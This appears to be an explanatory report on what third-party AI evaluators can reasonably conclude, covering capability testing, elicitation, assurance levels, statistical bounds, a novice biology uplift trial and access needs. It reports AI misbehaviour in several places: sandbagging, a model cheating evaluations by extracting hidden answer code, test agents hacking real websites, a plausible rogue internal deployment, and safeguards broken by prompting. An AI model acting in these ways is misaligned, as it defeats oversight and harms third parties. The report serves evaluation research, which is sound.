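# What can reasonably be demanded of third-party AI evaluators

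## Who are third-party AI evaluators, and what are they asked to vouch for?

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model or reviews the developer's claims about its safety, and that is separate from both the developer and the developer's customers. The developers discussed here are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable ("frontier") models. Evaluators include nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes. The practice dates from about 2023 and has no settled rules on what an evaluator should conclude or how firmly.

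Legislators and customers who turn to evaluators generally want to hear that a model is safe. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator who wrote a 2026 law on standards for evaluators, told United Nations officials that expert evaluation would hold AI companies "accountable so that they create safe products", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. But an evaluator can report only how a certain version of a model performed on certain tasks over certain days. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, until 2025 the AI Safety Institute) said from the start that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'" (*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, 2024). It does not guarantee that the feedback it gives developers is accurate, and it takes no responsibility for their decisions to release models.

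### The evaluators and their work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit known for measuring what models can do on their own, and it now also reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests models for abilities relevant to biological weapons. Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, is the most plainly commercial of the group. UK AISI works for the UK government and can draw on national security expertise that the others lack.

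Organizations called third-party AI evaluators do quite different jobs, sometimes for the same client. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three arrangements at Anthropic in October 2026. SecureBio was reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Six METR employees had office space and access to internal systems, and could publish findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Faculty was to test models and attack their safeguards. The phrase "outside experts evaluated the model" could describe any of these arrangements.

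The most familiar job is testing the model itself. Evaluators look mainly for dangerous capabilities, abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four techniques. Testers ask the model large sets of questions and grade the answers with software. They give it tools and a multi-step task to carry out as an agent, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a computer system. They have specialists probe it at length, a practice known as red-teaming. In uplift studies, they compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

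A model may do poorly on a test because it lacks the capability being tested, or because it has a hidden capability, meaning one that the test missed. This can happen because the test was weak or because the model did not perform at its best. Evaluators call getting a model to show its best performance elicitation, and they do it through better prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines "sandbagging" as a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. For these reasons, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds, meaning that the model can do at least this much and perhaps more.

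Testing safeguards is a separate job from testing capabilities, because a model can have a dangerous capability and still refuse to use it. To test safeguards, evaluators act as attackers and try to get past them. In work for a summit in November 2023, UK AISI and Faculty broke the safeguards of language models immediately with basic prompting, and needed only a couple of hours for more sophisticated methods. Those models are long out of date, but the exercise shows why it matters whether testers get a model with or without its safeguards. OpenAI has given biology and cybersecurity testers both versions of its models so that a refusal would not be mistaken for an inability. Readers who are told only that a model "did not help" can't tell which it was unless they also know which version was tested.

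Other evaluators read the developer's reasoning and may run no tests of their own. They often read a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence and stated assumptions to the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it worked from internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns a later Anthropic report, the evidence included a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

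Review can be the better choice even where testing is possible in principle. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to a high level of biological or cyber capability. Testing this required large training runs that few organisations outside the major laboratories can carry out. OpenAI therefore did the runs itself and asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and publicly explained why it rejected any recommendations it did not adopt. The assessors could comment usefully on the quality of the experiment, but they could not confirm from their own observation what the retrained model was able to do.

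The broadest job is to audit the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines this as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Its proposed audits would cover information security, the company's internal use of its own models, and how it makes safety decisions. The argument for this scope is that a model's risk depends partly on the people around it. Testing the model alone would not show whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it or how staff respond to worrying behaviour, two examples given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

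The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, names three functions for outside assessors in its technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The first is confirmation, in which the assessor checks the developer's own assessment by repeating tests, examining whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure, or checking whether the conclusion follows from the results. For instance, if a developer reports that its model falls narrowly below a danger threshold, the assessor might re-run the same tests. The second is robustness, in which the assessor applies methods of its own choosing to see whether the safety conclusion still holds. The third is supplementation, in which the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

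Supplementation involves no vouching. A virologist who designs a test for a developer's internal use has endorsed nothing, though readers who see the virologist's name in the model's documentation may well assume otherwise. The Frontier Model Forum also keeps control with its members, roughly as one would expect from developers. They decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, whose work complements internal processes and does not replace them. Still, the Forum gives reviewers the fairly demanding task of catching circular arguments, selective use of data, overconfidence about what attackers cannot do, and absence of evidence treated as evidence of absence.

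### From invited tests to embedded staff

Third-party evaluation began by invitation. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let a team from the Alignment Research Center, the group that became METR, test an early version. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts that the team needed to test the final model and do its own further training before it could reach a reliable judgement. That November the British government launched UK AISI, which went on to test models before release by agreement with the companies. By 2025 METR was reviewing risk reports as well as models. In the summer of 2026, AI agents undergoing controlled tests of their hacking skills attacked real businesses and government websites. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued that the usual test of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this,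 because the trouble arose much earlier in development. In September Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators, letting outside staff work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, and both companies signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the accord's pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic admitted METR's team in October. In November OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the terms but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise.

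### What accountants promise

Financial auditors have worked far longer than AI evaluators on how much an outside examiner can promise, and they have terms for the different levels. Their central term is "assurance", the degree of confidence that an independent examiner intends a conclusion to give readers.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on a list of checks in advance, such as counting the stock in one warehouse and matching fifty invoices to fifty payments. The accountant reports what each check found but leaves any overall conclusion to the readers.

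With limited assurance, the accountant does a moderate amount of work, mostly enquiries and analysis of the figures, and concludes in the negative that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. Reasonable assurance requires a full audit, in which the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a mistaken opinion to an acceptably low level, and then states positively that the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects. Auditing standards describe this assurance as high but not absolute, because auditors work from samples, rely on judgement, and can be deceived by a well-planned fraud. It is the highest level available, so even a profession with agreed accounting rules, licensed members and generations of practice does not guarantee that accounts are correct.

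Auditors call the difference between what they promise and what the public thinks they promise the expectation gap. Many investors take a clean audit opinion to mean that a company is sound and free of fraud, but the auditor has said only that the financial statements are, with reasonable assurance, free of material misstatement. When a company collapses a few months after a clean opinion, the public asks why the auditors gave no warning, and the answer that they followed their standards satisfies almost nobody. Clearer wording and wider duties for auditors can both narrow the gap.

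AI evaluation already has its own expectation gap. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* criticised UK AISI's approach for "failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe". The public plainly wants that assurance, but UK AISI had never offered it. Three months earlier, it had said publicly that it was not trying to designate any system as safe. The reason it gave, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, was that the science is "too nascent" for evaluations to work as certification.

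In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues try to bring some of the structure of accounting to AI evaluation. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to hold up even against deception. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) compares that level to the external assessments of the time, which involved some third-party testing and limited access. The levels grade how thorough an examination is and how much confidence its findings deserve. They don't specify what the examiner must be willing to state, and even a very thorough examination may justify only a limited claim.

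### Five demands

The five kinds of statement below are ordered from the least an evaluator might have to say to the most. Their names and order are this report's own and don't come from any standard. The examples all concern an imaginary model, Heron, and the risk that it helps someone make a biological weapon.

| Demand | What the evaluator must state | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | Which tests it ran, under what conditions, and what it found | "Over ten working days we put 300 virology questions to Heron with its safeguards off; it answered 22% correctly, and expert virologists answered 40%." |
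| Claim review | Whether the evidence supports a specific claim the developer has made | "The developer claims that Heron gives novices no substantial help with biological weapons; its evidence supports this for written advice but not for laboratory troubleshooting." |
| Bounded conclusion | That a capability lies below a stated level, under stated assumptions and for a stated period | "If Heron did not hold back in our tests and nobody retrains it, its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon will stay below the developer's threshold for the next six months." |
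| Risk opinion | An overall judgement of how risky the model or the developer's conduct is | "In our judgement the risk that Heron contributes to a biological attack is low, and the developer is managing it competently." |
| Certificate of absence | Without qualification, that the dangerous capability is not there or that the model is safe | "Heron cannot help anyone make a biological weapon." |

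For a test report, the evaluator needs to know only what its own staff did and saw, which is similar to an accountant's agreed-upon procedures engagement. For a claim review, it must also understand the developer's evidence and be free to judge it inadequate. The weakness of a claim review is that the developer picks the claim, so a narrow claim can pass easily while the risk people fear goes unexamined.

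In a bounded conclusion, the evaluator makes a claim about the model itself, not only about the tests or the developer's evidence, and so has to account for hidden capabilities. The conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, and a reader who skips the "if" in the sample sentence will take away a much stronger promise than the evaluator made.

The ranking of the risk opinion is debatable. "Low" is vaguer than "below the threshold", so it arguably commits the evaluator to less. The risk opinion ranks higher here because the evaluator must weigh many factors that no test of the model measures, such as who might want to misuse it, how well the safeguards will hold, and whether the company's managers will keep their word. In this respect it is more like a credit rating than an audit opinion. The certificate of absence is unconditional and has no equivalent in financial auditing, where even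 the strongest opinion stops short of certainty.

Evaluators already receive at least the first four of these requests. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a six-person team at OpenAI takes on questions such as whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, and whether models have tried to do so in internal use. A negative answer to the second question would be something like a bounded conclusion. METR's work at Anthropic goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the intended product as "evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks" of building its systems, which is a risk opinion.

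Whether a demand is reasonable depends on the evaluator's competence, how it is paid, and who suffers if its statement is false. Competence means that the evaluator can know what it has to state, given its skill, access, time and the state of the science. An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or future access has a reason to soften bad news, and the stronger the statement, the more that developer gains if it is favourable. Readers have less reason to rely on an evaluator that loses nothing by a mistaken reassurance, but one that could be ruined by a single honest mistake will either refuse the work or hedge until the statement is useless.

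Developers have given less attention to what evaluators stand to lose by being wrong than to their competence and how they are paid. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists four things an evaluator needs: expertise, financial and operational independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Expertise and access are part of competence, and independence is largely a matter of payment. Nothing on the list concerns what the evaluator stands to lose by being wrong. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", but that statement doesn't establish who is responsible for a mistaken evaluation.

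## Can testing show that a dangerous capability is absent?

Suppose an evaluator asks Heron, the imaginary model of the five sample statements, to break into a test network. A single success is enough to show that Heron can break into that network. If it fails 300 times, the evaluator knows only that those attempts failed with the prompts, tools and time used, and another tester might still get it to succeed in an afternoon.

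This asymmetry largely determines which of the five demands an evaluator can meet by testing. It doesn't affect the demand for a test report. For a bounded conclusion, the evaluator has to argue that the model's failures show a limit on what it can do, and for a certificate of absence that argument would have to be conclusive.

### From "failed the test" to "cannot do it"

Developers' safety plans rely heavily on models failing tests for dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, describe the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to complete these tasks. If it succeeds, the developer has to act, for example by holding back the release. If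 it fails, people infer that the model probably lacks dangerous capabilities and is safe to release, though they rarely say so outright.

Written out for Heron and cyberattacks, the inference runs as follows:

1. Heron failed the test tasks.
2. The testers got Heron's best performance, so it failed because it lacks the ability.
3. Any model able to carry out a serious cyberattack would have passed these tasks.
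4. The tasks cover every kind of cyberattack that Heron might carry out or assist.
5. Nobody will later give Heron tools or training that would let it succeed.
6. So Heron can't contribute to a serious cyberattack, now or later.

Only the first line is an observation. Lines 2 to 5 are assumptions, and any of them can be false even if the evaluator recorded every test result correctly.

Poor elicitation has made a model look far less capable at hacking than it was. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart describe these results in a companion paper, *What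 AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, and add that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the most out of a model. GPT-4 Turbo is long obsolete, and newer models may depend less on scaffolding because developers train them to work as agents, but the paper treats this as very uncertain.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose the scaffolding and fix spurious failures. They then run it on a larger, separate set. The remaining failures are better evidence that the model can't do those tasks, but they don't show how much better someone else could do with more time and new ideas.

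How thoroughly evaluators must draw out a model's capabilities depends on the threat. For human misuse, they need only do better than the likely attackers, and a developer can help by giving them a version without safety training or by letting them fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). Barnett and Thiergart think it may be defensible to assume that evaluators can do better than these attackers. Evaluators lose their advantage if the model's weights leak, and a hostile state could outspend any of them. If the threat is a model acting on its own, evaluators have to find nearly everything it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that they have. Models may also recognise a test or underperform on purpose, a concern evaluators raised with NPR. If they do, a clean result is weaker evidence that the capability is absent.

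Assuming that the tasks are representative means assuming that a model must be able to do them to carry out the dangerous act. Otherwise, failing them isn't evidence of safety. A model that can't write an attack program from scratch may still find a published one and use it, so a test of writing such programs wouldn't rule out a break-in. An average score can also mislead if the mix of tasks is unrepresentative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of internal tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. An evaluator who had sampled only the second kind would have badly underrated the agents.

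Evaluations miss threats that the testers don't think of. Testing whether Heron can find software flaws reveals little about whether it can talk an employee into giving up a password. Barnett and Thiergart believe that evaluators working with specialists might find every route that human attackers could find, though this would be hard to claim for state-backed attackers. A model acting autonomously might use routes that no human has noticed.

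The last assumption is about how the model will be used after testing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) pointed out that a model might use other models, released later, as tools. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task may also get what it lacks from documents a user gives it. A developer that offers its model only through its own servers can refuse to let users fine-tune it and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once the weights are published, the developer can do neither, so an evaluator has to assume that somebody will try every available method of making the model do the dangerous task.

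Barnett and Thiergart still want evaluators to test. They propose that regulation require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims, and that outside experts review the justifications. If a justification is inadequate, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond what the specific tests showed, and the regulator could halt development.

Barnett and Thiergart hold that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, so a regulator who applied their proposal strictly would stop frontier development almost immediately. Some readers will think that is the right result, and others will take it as a sign that the standard is too high. But a regulator could require evaluators to state their assumptions without requiring development to halt when those assumptions can't be justified. Stating an assumption takes only a sentence or two, and a reader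 who sees "assuming that nobody fine-tunes the model" can judge how likely that is.

Defending an assumption takes evidence, which the developer often holds. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sought some of this evidence by sending the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. This was better than leaving the assumptions unexamined, but METR still had to rely on OpenAI's word.

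### How many clean runs are enough?

Even if all the assumptions hold, testing can by chance miss a capability that appears only occasionally. Let *p* be the probability that Heron succeeds on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 300 straight failures, the evaluator can rule out values of *p* that would make that result very unlikely, which by convention means a probability of 5% or less. Solving (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 1%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that Heron succeeds less than about 1% of the time.

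A user who tries 1,000 times may still succeed. If the true success rate is 0.1% per attempt, a tenth of the upper limit from the tests, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With the same 0.1% rate, an evaluator would see no successes in 300 runs about three times in four.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 300 test runs are all clean | Chance that a user succeeds within 1,000 attempts |
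|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10% |
| 0.005% | 99% | 5% |

To keep that user's chance of success under 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.005%, and showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 58,000 runs without a single success. That is practical for short questions that a computer can mark, but hardly so for long agent tasks. A full METR evaluation of software skills involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task, and typically takes at least one to two weeks.

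A thousand attempts are only useful to someone who can recognise the one that worked. A hacker knows when a program has opened a locked system. A novice with a thousand sets of laboratory instructions can't easily tell which one is correct, and testing them all would take years. The same success rate can therefore be alarming for cyberattacks and tolerable for biology. An evaluator who reports a bound should say how many attempts a realistic user could make and check.

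Together, a model's users make an enormous number of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million, which is one harmful answer a day on average. Evaluations that sample only one or a few answers to each question would almost certainly miss such rare answers.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task often aren't independent evidence about other tasks. METR found that on tasks of about the length that GPT-5 completed half the time, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If repeated runs of a task nearly always end the same way, 300 runs spread over 50 tasks provide little more evidence than one run of each task. The evaluator could then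 say only that Heron would succeed at fewer than about 6% of such tasks, rather than the 1% given by the simple calculation.

### How far a clean result should move a reader

A reader can't tell from a bound on the success rate alone how likely the model is to have a hidden capability. They also need to know how likely the capability seemed before the test, and how often the test catches it when it is there.

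If 100 of 1,000 models like Heron have the hidden capability, the probability that any one of them has it is 10% before testing. If the test never raises a false alarm and catches half of the hidden cases, it gives 950 clean results, of which 50, or about 5%, are wrong. If it catches nine in ten, only 10 of 910 clean results are wrong, or about 1%. A clean result is therefore evidence that the capability is absent, and it can be strong evidence if the test catches most hidden cases.

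The catch rate is usually unknown. If it is one in ten, 90 of 990 clean results are wrong, and the probability that the capability is present has fallen only from 10% to 9%. A reader who started at 50% would also end up at 9%, even after a test that catches nine in ten. An evaluator can honestly report the same clean result in all of these cases, but how much confidence it justifies depends on the catch rate and the reader's starting probability.

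If two evaluators use similar tasks and prompting, they will tend to miss the same cases, so a second failure to find the capability adds little to the first. Using different methods helps more, and so can deeper access to the model.

### When the model outgrows the test

METR's best-known measure of AI performance on software tasks is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given reliability. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This "50% horizon" is not an upper limit on the tasks a model can complete, since the model also completes some longer ones.

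In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The difficulty is that once a model passes most of the hardest tasks, the tests provide little information about how much harder a task it could complete.

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests or using methods the instructions ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. The evaluation's result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

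| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts every shortcut as a failure, because a model that cheats hasn't done the task. But the model might also have been able to do the task without cheating, so this method could understate what it can do.

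METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls Critical for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This seems fair for a threshold as distant as full automation, where a rough estimate may be enough. The conclusion would have been much harder to defend if the threshold had been a 20-hour horizon, which lies inside both intervals that METR gave.

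The measurements had been getting less reliable for some time. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, a METR researcher estimated that the error was usually about a factor of two in either direction, and larger for the latest models (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

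By then, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. This is informative about the models as METR ran them, but it only records failures, so concluding that models cannot design evaluations still requires the usual assumptions.

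Some critics think the tests err in the opposite direction. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work, because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's own figures give this some support. In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, well short of even the lowest reading for Sol. If real work is harder than the tests, a model that fails the tests is more likely to fail outside them too. This is only limited reassurance, because some dangerous tasks are also tidy. An attacker trying to break into a computer, for example, gets a clear signal of success, much as a model does in a benchmark.

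### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to test whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give it to some people but not others, and compare how well they do a safer version of the task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests.

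Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine completions are too few to show that AI gives novices no help. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the work proved harder than their experts and pilot tests had suggested. They calculate that, at the completion rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such estimates of a test's catch rate are rare. A reader who initially thought there was a 10% chance that AI doubled the odds should still think there is about a 7% chance after this result.

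Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped modestly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

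The upper end of the pooled interval implies that these models probably didn't multiply these novices' success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. Experts don't agree on how much help would count as dangerous, so it's unclear whether that is reassuring. The trial also didn't establish the most that the models could do for anyone. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

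The trial was also slow. Its last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. GPT-5 became available to participants only partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. By November 2026 even those models were 15 months old. An eight-week trial with months of analysis won't fit into the days or weeks before a release, so the strongest evidence from trials with people tends to concern models that the leading developers have already replaced.

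### What would support a bounded conclusion?

Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on what a model can do. They are surely right if an upper bound means a guarantee, but a regulator may accept a probability, such as a less than 2% chance that Heron has a certain capability over the next six months. Evaluators sometimes have strong evidence of a negative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks for very long-term goals. The real disagreement is about whether anyone can estimate how much the tests miss, because without such an estimate the 2% is only a guess.

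An evaluator can allow for some of the ability it fails to elicit by testing the model on tasks much easier than the dangerous one, which provides a safety margin. If Heron fails even the simple parts of an attack, it could carry out the whole attack only if poor elicitation had led the evaluator to greatly underestimate it. The jump from 5% to 71% in the GPT-4 Turbo example suggests that the margin should be wide. Barnett and Thiergart object that the easier capabilities may not appear first, and that easy and dangerous ones could arrive together between one round of tests and the next. Their objection is strongest when a developer uses tests of a current model to vouch for a future one. For a finished model, the evaluator need only show that the dangerous task requires the easier skill, though this still takes substantial evidence.

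Testers can measure their unknown catch rate directly with planted cases. The developer, or another evaluator, prepares models known to have a capability that ordinary testing doesn't reveal and mixes them with models that lack it, without telling the testers which is which. If the testers catch all of 29 planted cases, they can say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of cases like these. If they initially thought a model had a 10% chance of having the capability, a clean result would then lower that probability to about 1%.

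Success at finding planted capabilities may not carry over to capabilities that arose in ordinary training, because the planted ones may be easier to find. Testers can plant a harmless stand-in so that nobody has to build a dangerous model, but this makes the resemblance to a real case more doubtful. Even so, readers would learn more from a published record of planted cases found and missed than from any description of how hard the testers tried, and an evaluator that stands to lose by missing a danger would have good reason to keep such a record.

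A bounded conclusion also needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, comes close to this form. METR put the model's 50% horizon between 75 and 350 minutes and judged it a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because there had been no risk-critical change in its architecture, its training incentives or the means available to it. Seven months later, METR's lowest reading for Sol was nearly twice the top of that range. The earlier conclusion may well have been correct for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but within months it was out of date as a guide to OpenAI's newest model. For Heron, the events that end a conclusion early could sensibly include a new version, permission for users to fine-tune it, and a published technique that sharply raises the scores of similar models.

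Statistical forecasting may reduce the number of test runs needed to reach a conclusion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a given harmful behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. By extending the trend, they could forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead combines methods for steering a model with established statistics for rare events. Both approaches work best if later queries resemble the ones tested, which may well be true of ordinary users' queries but not of those from a determined attacker, who will look for queries that differ.

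After release, users will make far more attempts than any evaluator could, and a developer that monitors them can learn whether the evaluator was wrong to conclude that a capability was absent. In the Sol evaluation, METR took some reassurance from OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use, which had revealed relevant incidents. An evaluator can make its conclusion conditional on the developer monitoring use and promptly reporting what it finds. This helps most with harms that start small and leave time to withdraw the model. It helps little if the first success would be a catastrophe, and it is useless for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't see what people do with it on their own machines.

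## How much access, time and skill do stronger conclusions need?

An evaluator who can use Heron only through its public website usually can't tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or was unable to help. To find out, they need access that only the developer can give. After its first year of testing, UK AISI listed four kinds: a "helpful-only" version of the model (one without the training to refuse harmful requests), the ability to switch safeguards off, the ability to fine-tune, and regular talks with the staff who know the model best.

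The table estimates the minimum an evaluator would need to meet each of the five demands. It draws on UK AISI's testing times, *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage and colleagues, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a survey of access methods by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026).

| Demand | Access | Time | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | Public interface for the product as sold; a version without safeguards for capabilities | Days to two weeks | Test design, software engineering, specialists to write and mark tasks |
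| Claim review | The developer's test methods, results and transcripts; staff interviews; enough model access to repeat some tests | Weeks to months | Also statistics and practice in judging safety arguments |
| Bounded conclusion | Model without safeguards, reasoning traces and fine-tuning; preferably the weights and details of the training data | At least a month, then regular updates | Also specialists in elicitation, in model internals and in the threat concerned |
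| Risk opinion | All of this for internal models too, with incident reports, security arrangements, decision records and interviews across the company | Several months, preferably continuous | Also information security, company governance and knowledge of likely attackers |
| Certificate of absence | No known access is enough | No known period is enough | No known expertise is enough |

Claim reviews vary most in the access, time and skill they need, because these depend on the claim. If Heron's developer claims only that the model scored 22% on a certain test, an evaluator can rerun the test in an afternoon. If it claims that staff never use Heron without monitoring, the evaluator needs logs, interviews and a way to detect unlogged use.

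An alarming conclusion about risk also takes less evidence than a reassuring one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR judged it plausible that agents in use inside AI companies could have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any human knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. An outsider with only the public models could not have studied this properly. But even with its access, METR would have found it much harder to support the opposite conclusion, because it would have had to rule out every way agents might launch such a deployment.

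### How access changes the errors

Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model into three grades. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the responses. The fullest black-box access also includes the helpful-only version, earlier versions saved during training, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The chain of thought can help an evaluator distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real limit on ability, though it doesn't always show how the model reached its answer.

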